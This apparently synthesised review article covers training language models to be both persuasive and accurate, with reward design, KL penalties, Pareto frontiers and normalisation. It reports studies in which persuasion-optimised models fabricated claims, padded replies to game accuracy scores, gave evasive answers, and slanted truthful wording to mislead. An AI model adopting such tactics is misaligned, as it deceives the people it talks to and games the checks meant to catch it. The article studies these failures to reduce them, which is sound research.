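# Training language models to be persuasive and accurate: weighted rewards, accuracy constraints, reranking and adjustable policies

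## The two objectives and what it means to trade them off

A large language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, according to probabilities it learned from a large amount of text. Developers usually then train the model further to give its replies qualities they want. Two such qualities are persuasiveness, meaning how much the replies change people's minds, and accuracy, meaning how far the factual claims in the replies are true. Training for both is a problem in multi-objective optimisation, the study of choices in which several quantities matter and the option that does best on one often does worse on another.

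Plenty of honest work, such as health campaigns, needs both persuasion and accuracy. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, ran a randomised trial with 1,297 parents of children not known to have had the vaccine against human papillomavirus, a cause of cervical and other cancers. Some parents talked for at least three minutes with a chatbot instructed to encourage vaccination, some read government health materials, and some got no message. Compared with no message, the standard chatbot raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by about half a standard deviation. The government materials did about as well, and the chatbot's effect had disappeared by day 45. A health agency could reasonably want a more persuasive chatbot. But because a chatbot composes each reply on the spot, officials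 can't check its answers in advance as they can a leaflet, and some answers may be wrong. In 2024, the World Health Organization's health chatbot, SARAH, gave some wrong medical answers, as Fortune (2024) reported.

Fundraising is another example. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested a language model against 18 professional canvassers. After a text conversation, each potential donor could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the model raised about 21 pence more per person and the canvassers about 7 pence more. The researchers had told the model to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and it could get any of those facts wrong. The UK's Fundraising Regulator states in *Using the code* that fundraisers "must not mislead people when asking for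 donations". The regulator also holds charities accountable for their use of AI, and has warned them about output that sounds believable but is incorrect, according to the charity-sector outlet Civil Society.

A developer probably can't rely on listeners to resist a chatbot that makes things up. In the same research, which also covered political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasive impact. Rewarding a model only for belief shift (the change in a listener's stated agreement or probability after the conversation) therefore tells the developer almost nothing about whether its claims are true, so the developer has to measure accuracy separately.

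Optimising for persuasion alone has lowered accuracy in experiments. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found in a large UK study that the most persuasive training and prompting methods also reduced accuracy. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to win over a simulated juror, and fabrications per game more than quadrupled. These results alone do not show that the loss is unavoidable, because a persuasion-only reward does not penalise false claims.

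One possible explanation for the political result in *How do AI models persuade?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities, is that a model runs out of reliable facts as it makes more claims. If so, the falsehoods are a by-product of the number of claims, and a developer might be able to remove many of them without making the model much less persuasive.

There is some direct evidence that a model can be made more accurate with little loss of persuasiveness. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. When it argued against the theory, it lowered belief by 12.9 points out of 100. With an added instruction to use only accurate arguments, it lowered belief by 11.0 points, a difference that could easily be chance,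 and the average truth rating of its claims rose from 87.0 to 89.9. When it argued *for* the theory, the same instruction cut its effect from 11.9 points to 4.6. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so the instruction reduced persuasion much more when the model was usually arguing for something false. The experiment changed the prompt, involved no training, and compared separately recruited groups. Still, it suggests that a vaccine campaign would lose much less persuasiveness by staying accurate than a campaign with a weak case would.

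### How developers change a model's replies

Researchers call a language model a *policy* when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply, given the conversation so far. The usual notation is π(y | x), with x for the conversation and y for the reply. The developer chooses between policies by judging the replies each would send across many conversations.

The simplest way to change a policy is *supervised fine-tuning*. The developer collects example replies with the desired quality and trains the model to imitate them word by word. For the vaccine chatbot, these could be replies that persuaded a hesitant parent and passed a fact-check. The examples show the model what good replies look like, but not how much better one reply is than another or which replies to avoid.

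That information comes from a *reward model*, a second model that the developer trains to give any reply a numerical score. In the standard recipe, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), people compare replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. A developer who wants both persuasion and accuracy needs a separate score for each.

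*Reinforcement learning* then puts a score to use. The policy generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring replies become more probable and low-scoring ones less. The cycle repeats many times. The trouble is that a reward model only approximates what the developer wants, and a policy that training pushes hard enough will find replies with high scores and poor quality. Developers therefore usually add a *KL penalty* (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the starting model. The full objective is

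$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the trained policy matches the starting model and grows as they diverge. Suppose there are only two possible replies, the starting model gives each half the time, and the reward is 1 for one and 0 for the other. With β = 1, the policy that maximises the objective gives the better reply 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of this method to language models, gave the main reason for the penalty, which is to keep the policy within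 the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful.

*Reranking*, or best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged. The developer has it write n candidate replies, scores each one with a chosen rule, and sends only the highest-scoring reply. This requires extra computation in every conversation. The whole procedure still takes in a conversation and produces a randomly sampled reply, so it is itself a policy, as *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) states explicitly. A developer can therefore plot a reranked model and a retrained one on the same chart and compare them directly.

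### The frontier, and the dip in it

Picture that chart with accuracy along the bottom and persuasion up the side, more being better on both. Each policy is one point. Let persuasion be the average belief shift in points, and let accuracy be the average over replies of a truth score from 0 to 100. Suppose a developer has four policies to choose from, with invented numbers:

| Policy | Persuasion | Accuracy |
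|---|---|---|
| Bold | 12 | 70 |
| Sloppy | 5 | 75 |
| Balanced | 6 | 80 |
| Cautious | 4 | 90 |

Balanced beats Sloppy on both objectives, so no sensible developer would pick Sloppy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines one policy as *dominating* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto frontier*, which here consists of Bold, Balanced and Cautious. Along the frontier, the developer can improve on one objective only by doing worse on the other.

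Now draw a straight line from Bold, at the upper left, to Cautious, at the lower right. Above an accuracy of 80, the line passes through a persuasion of 8. Balanced sits at 6, below the line, so the frontier dips inward there. A stretch of frontier that lies below the straight line between two other attainable outcomes is a *non-convex part*. (The vocabulary is confusing. A frontier that bulges outward is, to a mathematician, the graph of a concave function. People call it convex because the region underneath it is a convex set.)

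The dip matters when the developer adds the two scores together. Suppose each point of belief shift is worth k points of accuracy, and the developer picks the policy with the highest total. Cautious wins when k is below 2.5, and Bold wins when it is above 2.5. At exactly 2.5, those two tie at 100 and Balanced gets 95. Balanced doesn't win at any value of k, even though no other policy on the list dominates it and a developer might reasonably prefer it.

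Roijers and colleagues illustrate the same point with a mine owner who can dig at one of three sites. Two have a different mineral each, and the third has both minerals but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site, perhaps because it partly satisfies two sets of clients, even though it would not be the most valuable site at any pair of mineral prices.

The developer could instead use Bold in half of the conversations and Cautious in the other half. This *mixing* gives an average persuasion of 8 at an average accuracy of 80, which makes it more persuasive than Balanced and equally accurate. Once mixtures count as policies, Balanced is no longer on the frontier, and proofs about whether a frontier can dip depend heavily on which policies they allow. But under the mixture, half of the parents deciding about a vaccine talk to Bold, whose replies average 70 for accuracy. A health agency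 could well prefer an average of 80 for every parent, even though Balanced is two points less persuasive than the mixture.

Higher values are not always better on both axes of published charts, so the dip can look different from chart to chart. Wei and colleagues plot persuasion against the use of misaligned strategies such as fabrication, and lower use is better. *SURF* (2026), on methods for tracing a frontier evenly, treats every objective as a loss to minimise, so the best outcomes lie at the lower left and a non-convex part rises above the straight line. On any of these charts, a non-convex part lies on the far side of the straight line from the corner where both objectives would be at their best.

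### Four kinds of method

The methods for getting persuasion and accuracy together fall into four families, and each asks the developer for a different decision.

With a *weighted sum*, the developer picks a weight for each reward and trains on the weighted total. This is the easiest approach to set up, since any reinforcement-learning method that works for one reward works for the sum. But it is hard to predict what outcome a given weight will produce. In the example, moving k from 2.4 to 2.6 drops accuracy from 90 to 70 in one step.

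With an *accuracy floor*, the developer sets a minimum accuracy and chooses the most persuasive policy that meets it. The floor can apply to the average over replies or to each reply separately. Roijers and colleagues treat constraints as fundamentally different from ordinary objectives, because a policy that misses the floor ranks below every policy that meets it, however persuasive the failing policy is. With a floor of 80, the developer would choose Balanced from the four policies above.

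With *reranking*, the developer picks a rule for selecting a reply in each conversation, such as "of the eight candidates, send the most persuasive one with an accuracy score of at least 80". The rule can be a weighted sum, a floor, or a non-linear formula such as the product of the two scores. Non-linear formulas can also be used as training rewards.

With a *weight-conditioned policy*, the developer picks a range of weights and trains one model that takes the weights as an input, so a setting within that range can be chosen after training. A charity could then try several settings and read the replies before deciding. This is useful because, as Roijers and colleagues argue, people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose from actual alternatives.

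## Turning persuasion and accuracy into training signals

All four approaches depend on how well the two scores measure persuasion and accuracy. If a reply can mislead a parent and still get a good accuracy score, neither a weighted sum nor an accuracy floor will stop it.

### Scoring persuasion

The most direct way to measure belief shift is to ask people, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did in their UK study, which also had a control group with no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so the 56,283 that the researchers later used as training data took roughly 8,400 hours of people's time. Reinforcement learning would require even more time, because the policy keeps changing and people would have to rate new replies at every step. Ratings taken straight after a chat can also overstate the lasting effect. A month later, 36% to 42%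 of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Training on immediate ratings gives a model no extra reward for choosing arguments whose effects last.

A reward model is cheaper. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on those conversations to predict belief shift from the dialogue so far, then used it to pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. But a reward model learns whatever correlated with belief shift in its data. In this study, that included the number of factual claims, with each extra claim associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the reward model chose replies for open-weight models, persuasion rose by 2.3 points, conversations contained about one more claim, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. A policy trained extensively to maximize such a reward model's score could learn to keep adding claims well after they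 stop influencing real listeners.

The cheapest option is to have another language model play the listener. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a persuader this way. After each exchange, they put three yes/no questions to the listener model in a copy of the conversation that they then threw away. One asked whether the listener was now more open to the proposal. Each question's score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". With B_t as the average of the three scores after turn t, the reward for that turn is

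$$r_t=\frac{B_t-B_{t-1}}{2}$$

They reward the change because rewarding the level would credit the persuader for listeners who were already receptive. But a policy could earn this reward by making the listener feel steadily better without asking for a decision, so they also add a final reward based mainly on the outcome, worth +3 for full acceptance and −3 for rejection. The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained on final rewards alone. None of these rewards includes accuracy, so an invented statistic that wins the listener over still earns the full reward.

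Simulated listeners may also change their minds in ways that people don't. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had models play a court that hears evidence from historical London trials and reports a probability of guilt. By default, the large models came fairly close to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. People often depart from it. One model of how they do so is

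$$\text{new odds}=(\text{old odds})^{\alpha}\times(\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Setting α = β = 1 gives Bayes' rule. Under that rule, a parent who thinks there is a 20% chance that a vaccine is worthwhile (odds of 1 to 4) moves to 50% after hearing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. A parent who underreacts to evidence (β = 0.5) moves only to 33%, and one who gives too little weight to the starting belief (α = 0.5) moves to 67%.

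Large models could imitate such listeners when the prompt described the rule, but small models needed extra training. Persuaders trained against varied listeners achieved 2.5% to 12% more belief change than those trained only against Bayesian ones, even when GPT-5-mini was the listener. A developer who uses simulated listeners should therefore vary them and still test the result on some real people.

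### Checking the claims

Researchers usually measure accuracy by splitting a reply into separate claims and checking each one. In VeriScore, a common pipeline of this kind, one language model extracts the verifiable claims, a search engine finds web pages for each, and a language model decides whether the pages support the claim. This is slow, averaging two minutes per reply. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut the average to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, with 32 high-end graphics processors used only for checking.

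Automated checks agree fairly well with people. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their system with professional fact-checkers and found a correlation of 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for their accuracy. That is good enough for comparing averages over thousands of conversations, but a training reward has to be right about individual replies, and automated checks are wrong more often when they reject a claim than when they accept one. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled 300 claims. The automated checker VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, and the two people matched each other on 78%. Where both people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

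VeriScore gives a true claim with no support in the search results the same label as a false one, so a reward built on it will push a model towards well-documented facts and away from true but obscure ones. Results also depend heavily on the choice of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the wider web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the models changed.

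A developer can avoid live search by collecting the evidence before training. For a vaccine campaign, this could be the health agency's approved documents. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, saved up to ten web pages per prompt before training and used a model to check whether anything in the reply contradicted them. Checking the whole reply at once made training two to four times faster than checking claim by claim. But this check would pass an invented story about a child's recovery, because nothing in the agency's documents would contradict it. Requiring the documents to support every claim would reject the story, but also any true claims that the documents leave out. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts prepared before training and rewards a model for covering the relevant facts as well as for making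 true claims, which discourages it from saying almost nothing.

### What different accuracy scores reward

The developer still has to combine the verdicts on individual claims into one score, and different formulas encourage different behaviour. Suppose a vaccine chatbot drafts four replies. "Padded" is "Full" plus ten true facts about the history of vaccination.

| Draft | True claims | False claims | Penalty of 1 per false claim | Share true | Pass mark of 90% true |
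|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Short | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | pass |
| Full | 8 | 2 | −2 | 80% | fail |
| Padded | 18 | 2 | −2 | 90% | pass |

If the score is a count of false claims, Evasive does as well as Short, and the safest policy is to say nothing that anyone could check. If it is the share of true claims, Padded beats Full, even though the parent hears the same two falsehoods. Padded also reaches the pass mark, so removing the falsehoods would not increase its reward. Under a stricter mark that allows no false claims, a reply that already contains one receives no further penalty for a second. If more claims are more persuasive, the persuasion reward will then favour adding false ones.

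The treatment of replies without claims can greatly change the result. One method that Amatya and colleagues tested produced a model that usually gave one-word answers to open-ended instructions. Its average share of supported claims was 10% when replies without claims counted as zero, and 78% when the researchers left them out. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues dealt with such replies by adding one to the denominator, so a reply with F supported claims out of T scores F/(T + 1). Evasive then gets 0, but Padded now scores higher than Short, at 0.86 compared with 0.80.

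Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write long factual answers. Their full reward was

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the reply beats the original model's reply}]$$

The middle term rewards detail. The last term is worth μ when a language model judges the new reply better than one from the model before training. Across six sets of prompts, they got these averages:

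| Training reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per reply | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of supported claims only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share and comparison (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's reply to the original model's. Rewarding detail improved both factual measures but made the replies worse, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the comparison term to the plain share reward lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points and raised the win rate above 50%.

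Chen, Asai and colleagues compared two rewards, one based on the share of a reply's claims that were supported and a pass/fail one that a reply failed if it contained a single contradiction. For their larger model, 61.9% of claims in long replies were wrong before training. The share reward reduced this to 40.6% and the pass/fail reward to 37.5%. The model's score on a benchmark of general chat quality fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with the share reward, but only to 53.9 with pass/fail. In biographies, the pass/fail model made 13.6 claims per reply instead of 30.0, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so it had mostly dropped claims it would have got wrong. When the KL penalty was too weak, though, the model wrote very short, uninformative replies.

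Neither experiment rewarded persuasion. A persuasive chatbot might lose more from dropping half its claims, because in the political study belief shift closely followed the number of claims.

The size of the factual gains is also somewhat uncertain. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five factuality methods, including the one from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and could not fully reproduce any of them. In that method's original set-up, the share of supported claims in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, but they used a tenth of the original training steps, so this doesn't refute the published gain. They did confirm the padding problem, finding that biographies earned higher rewards when they contained more claims that were true but irrelevant. The evidence that models can exploit these scores is therefore firmer than the evidence on how much the scores improve accuracy.

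### When every fact is right

A reply can also mislead without making a false claim. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests for this with 160 scenarios in areas such as finance, healthcare and law. Each scenario has six facts that the model must treat as true, three in favour of an option and three against it. The model writes one summary under neutral instructions and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment in an insurance plan.

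Across 12 model configurations, the goal hardly changed which facts appeared. Summaries included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts under neutral instructions and 98.5% with a goal. The distortion came from the order and wording of the facts. In pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often with a goal. The researchers also had a model score the wording of each fact as 1 if it helped the institution's goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it hurt the goal. The average score was 0.20 higher with a goal, and all 12 configurations shifted in the same direction.

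In the insurance example, a maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and a refusal to cover most out-of-network care became an "emergency safety net". A claim checker would accept the figure with or without "just", but human readers did notice the difference. Two annotators compared the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest, without knowing which summary in each pair was written with a goal. They judged the summary written with a goal more misleading in 56% of their verdicts on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring ones.

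These models were only given an instruction. Training on both persuasion and a claim-by-claim accuracy score would probably increase the distortion, because slanted wording can make text more persuasive without lowering the accuracy score.

One way to catch some of this is to check what the listener ends up believing. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, proposed a measure called *belief misalignment*, which they also used as a penalty in training:

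$$R_{\text{misalignment}}=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert\phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert\phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big)$$

φ is a list of facts, each marked 1 if true and 0 if false. The listener's probabilities for those facts are b_0 before the conversation and b_n after the speaker's n messages. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. A positive score means the listener has moved away from the truth.

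Suppose a house has no garage but is on a quiet street, and a buyer starts out 50% sure that it has a garage and 50% sure that the street is quiet. The buyer's beliefs are then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 away from the truth. The seller truthfully says, over two messages, that there is plenty of room for cars. The buyer is now 90% sure there is a garage and still 50% sure the street is quiet, which is a distance of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The score is therefore (1.4 − 1.0)/2 = 0.2, even though the seller made no false claims.

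Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 annotators to rate deception in 60 simulated dialogues, to see which measure best matched people's judgments. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with the ratings, compared with 0.609 for counting falsehoods. The gap is uncertain because there were so few dialogues. If they are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.67 to 0.87 and 0.42 to 0.75, which overlap. The size of any belief change, towards or away from the truth, did nearly as well at 0.738. A language model also supplied the listener's beliefs, so belief misalignment has the same problems as simulated listeners.

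Belief misalignment also has loopholes as a training signal. Because the formula divides by the number of messages, a speaker can halve the score for the same deception by sending twice as many messages. Because it adds up all the facts, teaching the listener a few trivial truths can offset one serious falsehood. It also requires a list of relevant facts with known answers, which is easy to write for a house but much harder for an open conversation about vaccines. It would miss the "just $8,900" summary if the list contained only the figure, since the reader would still believe the right number. A developer would have to add an item such as whether a typical family could afford the plan, which doesn't have a simple true or false answer.

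The measure suits honest campaigns in one respect. If a campaign promotes a true belief that is on the list, persuading someone of it lowers the misalignment, so it raises both the persuasion and accuracy rewards.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Once both scores exist, a developer who wants to weight them equally might just add them. This often gives one of them nearly all the influence. The reason is clearest in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm. GRPO samples several replies to the same prompt and compares each reply's total reward R_i with the rest of the group:

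$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training then favours replies with a positive A. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that, for large groups, if two rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with A is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total.

Suppose persuasion scores have a standard deviation of 5 within a group of replies, accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Their total then has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, and its correlation is 0.98 with persuasion but only 0.20 with accuracy. A reply that is 2 points above average on accuracy (two standard deviations) and 2.5 points below average on persuasion (half a standard deviation) has a total half a point below average, so training makes it less probable.

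Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect in English-to-Japanese translation, where they rewarded both accuracy and readability, and readability scores varied more. With plain GRPO, a small Llama model's average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability.

Their solution is to divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding:

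$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)}-\text{mean}(r^{(k)})}{\text{std}(r^{(k)})}$$

The weights w_k were equal. In the example above, the reply's total becomes 2/1 − 2.5/5 = +1.5, so training makes the reply more probable. In the translation task, the same Llama model this time improved slightly on both measures, to 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. *GDPO* (2026) normalises the rewards in the same way and then rescales their sum across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

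Normalising within each group makes the rate at which training trades persuasion for accuracy vary from prompt to prompt, so the developer no longer controls it. If every reply to one parent is between 97% and 98% accurate, dividing by that small spread makes a difference of one percentage point count as much as a difference of 20 points in another conversation. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead measures each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on replies from the model before reinforcement learning, and keeps those values fixed, so the rate stays constant. However, the rewards may drift out of balance as the policy changes and their spreads grow or shrink.

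Normalisation also doesn't correct for overlap between rewards. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards strengthen each other's influence on the total. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to persuasion and two accuracy scores, one from a claim checker and one from belief misalignment with its sign reversed. In the extreme case where the two accuracy scores always agree and neither is correlated with persuasion, accuracy is counted twice, so each accuracy score has a correlation of 0.89 with the normalised total, compared with 0.45 for persuasion.

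## When the frontier is non-convex, and for which policies

Even when both scores are on the same scale, maximizing a weighted sum can miss a reasonable compromise, as it missed Balanced in the earlier four-policy example. Whether this leaves the developer worse off depends on which policies are under consideration and how accuracy is averaged. Suppose a vaccine chatbot can reply in three styles, each with invented scores for persuasion and accuracy. Persuasion is the average belief shift in points. Accuracy is, for now, the share of true claims in a reply, averaged over replies.

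| Style | Persuasion | Accuracy | Claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.95 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 0.88 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 0.70 | 22 |

No style dominates another, since each step from A to B to C gains persuasion and loses accuracy. The developer picks the style with the highest value of

$$\text{persuasion}+\lambda\times\text{accuracy}$$

A scores 4 + 0.95λ, B scores 5 + 0.88λ and C scores 10 + 0.70λ. B beats A only when λ is below 14.3 and beats C only when λ is above 27.8, so B is not the best of the three at any λ. A and C tie at λ = 24, where each scores 26.8 and B scores 26.12.

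B never has the highest weighted reward because the persuasion lost per percentage point of accuracy falls as accuracy rises. Moving from C to B loses 5 points of persuasion and gains 18 percentage points of accuracy, a loss of 0.28 points per percentage point. Moving from B to A loses 1 point and gains 7 percentage points, a loss of 0.14. Any weight on accuracy high enough to favor B over C therefore also favors A over B. If a model could drop its least persuasive falsehoods first, the early gains in accuracy would sacrifice the least persuasion and the frontier would bulge outward. A dip is more likely when even a modest gain in accuracy requires a completely different way of arguing.

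### The supporting line

The same result can be shown on a chart with accuracy on the horizontal axis and persuasion on the vertical axis. Outcomes with the same total lie on a straight line that falls by λ points of persuasion for each unit of accuracy. Maximising the total means sliding this line up and to the right as far as it can go while still touching an attainable outcome. Every attainable outcome then lies on or below the line, which is called a *supporting line*.

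A weighted sum can select an outcome only if the outcome has a supporting line, meaning a line through it with no other outcome above. B has none, because every line through B leaves A or C above it. At B's accuracy, the straight line from A to C has a persuasion of 5.68, so B's persuasion would have to exceed 5.68 for some λ to select it.

### What changes when the policy can randomise

Suppose the developer mixes the styles instead, using A in 72% of conversations and C in the other 28%. The averages are then

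$$0.72\times0.95+0.28\times0.70=0.88,\qquad 0.72\times4+0.28\times10=5.68$$

This mixture is as accurate as B and 0.68 points more persuasive, so B, like Balanced, is no longer on the frontier. Nothing is lost, then, when weighted sums fail to select B.

The same argument works for any set of styles. If each conversation has a single reply, a policy's average score on objective i is

$$V_i(\pi)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r_i(x,y)$$

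where p(x) is how often conversation x occurs and r_i is the score of a reply. The formula multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds up the results. Averaging the probabilities of two policies therefore averages their scores:

$$V\big(t\,\pi_A+(1-t)\,\pi_C\big)=t\,V(\pi_A)+(1-t)\,V(\pi_C)$$

The set of attainable outcomes is then convex, because every point on the line between two attainable outcomes is also attainable. By a standard theorem, a convex set has a supporting line at every boundary point, so there is one at every point on the frontier, which is part of the boundary.

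Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, studied decisions that unfold over several steps, as in a conversation, with a finite number of situations and actions. They proved that if policies may randomise, the attainable outcomes form a convex shape with flat sides and corners, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the objectives with all weights positive.

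For deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation, they showed that weighted sums can miss some of the frontier. Their example has four actions with scores of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.65, 0.3) on two objectives. The action scoring (0.65, 0.3) dominates (0.6, 0.2) and no other action dominates it, so it is on the frontier. But it never has the highest weighted sum, because (1, 0) beats it when the first objective has more than half the weight and (0.5, 0.5) beats it otherwise. A policy that takes (0.5, 0.5) 70% of the time and (1, 0) 30% of the time averages (0.65, 0.35), which equals (0.65, 0.3) on the first objective and is higher on the second.

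A developer balancing persuasion and accuracy needs to mix at most two policies. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a mix of at most K deterministic policies is enough for K objectives. This holds for any scoring rule that always rewards raising one objective's average while the others stay the same. The mixing doesn't have to be random. Roijers and colleagues describe an agent that can score (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1) at each step. By alternating between the first two, it averages 1.5 on both objectives. The vaccine chatbot could likewise use A in 18 of every 25 conversations and C in the other 7.

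### Choosing a point on a flat edge

Even if a weighted sum can select every point on the frontier, it may not let the developer choose among them. A, C and all their mixtures score 26.8 at λ = 24, so training could end at any of them. The best policy is pure C at λ = 23 and pure A at λ = 25. Qiu and colleagues consider this a practical weakness of weighted sums even when policies can randomise, which is one reason they prefer Tchebycheff scalarization, a non-linear rule. A developer who wants an accuracy of 0.88 can instead train A and C separately and set the proportions of the mixture by hand.

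A KL penalty also breaks the tie. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, give the formula for the best policy under a weighted reward R with penalty strength β:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model uses each of the three styles a third of the time and β is 0.1. At λ = 24.4, the formula gives 73% A, 27% C and almost no B. As λ rises from about 22 to 26, the policy moves smoothly from nearly all C to nearly all A. The penalised model can therefore produce a mixture of A and C by itself, but the developer has to find this fairly narrow range of λ.

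Zhong and colleagues also extended the convexity result to language models, assuming the model can represent any probability distribution over replies. A model can choose randomly between the two styles when it samples the first word on which they differ, and the rest of the reply can keep to that style because each later word depends on the words before it.

The proof assumes that a mixture's KL-penalised reward equals the weighted average of its components' rewards, which is only approximately true. The error is harmless for the usual reinforcement-learning objective, because a mixture's KL divergence from the starting model is never greater than the weighted average of its components' divergences. If A and C never produce the same reply, the KL term for the 72:28 mixture is 0.59 lower than that average, so the mixture's penalised score is slightly above the straight line between A and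 C.

As the theory predicts, Zhong and colleagues found convex frontiers in their experiments, which included training for helpfulness and harmlessness. This is only indirect evidence that the frontier for persuasion and accuracy is also convex.

### Papers that take a non-convex frontier for granted

Weighted sums can't reach non-convex regions of a frontier, but the frontier for a language model that samples its replies may not have any. Recent alignment papers often mention this limitation without saying which policies it applies to. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) says weighting cannot reach non-convex regions "regardless of the weight distribution". *One Model for All* (2026) makes a similar point about standard multi-objective training of language models, and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the limitation "well-established".

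Some work outside language models is more careful. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (Shu, Shang et al., 2024) mentions the limitation of weighted sums but uses them because the problem is convex over the set of all policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based on the current state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) examines separately for each class of policies whether a scoring rule can find every Pareto-optimal policy.

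*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) has a stronger case for its warning that large non-convex regions "may remain unreachable". It concerns models that blend expert components through learned gates, which limit the possible policies, so the frontier could have a real dip. Even then, choosing at random between two gate settings would fill in the dip if performance is measured by average scores.

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve maths problems correctly, concisely and clearly, and adjusted the reward during training. They argue that fixed weights "provably" miss non-convex frontiers, and that the problem is especially serious for language models because a model's scores are a highly non-convex function of its parameters.

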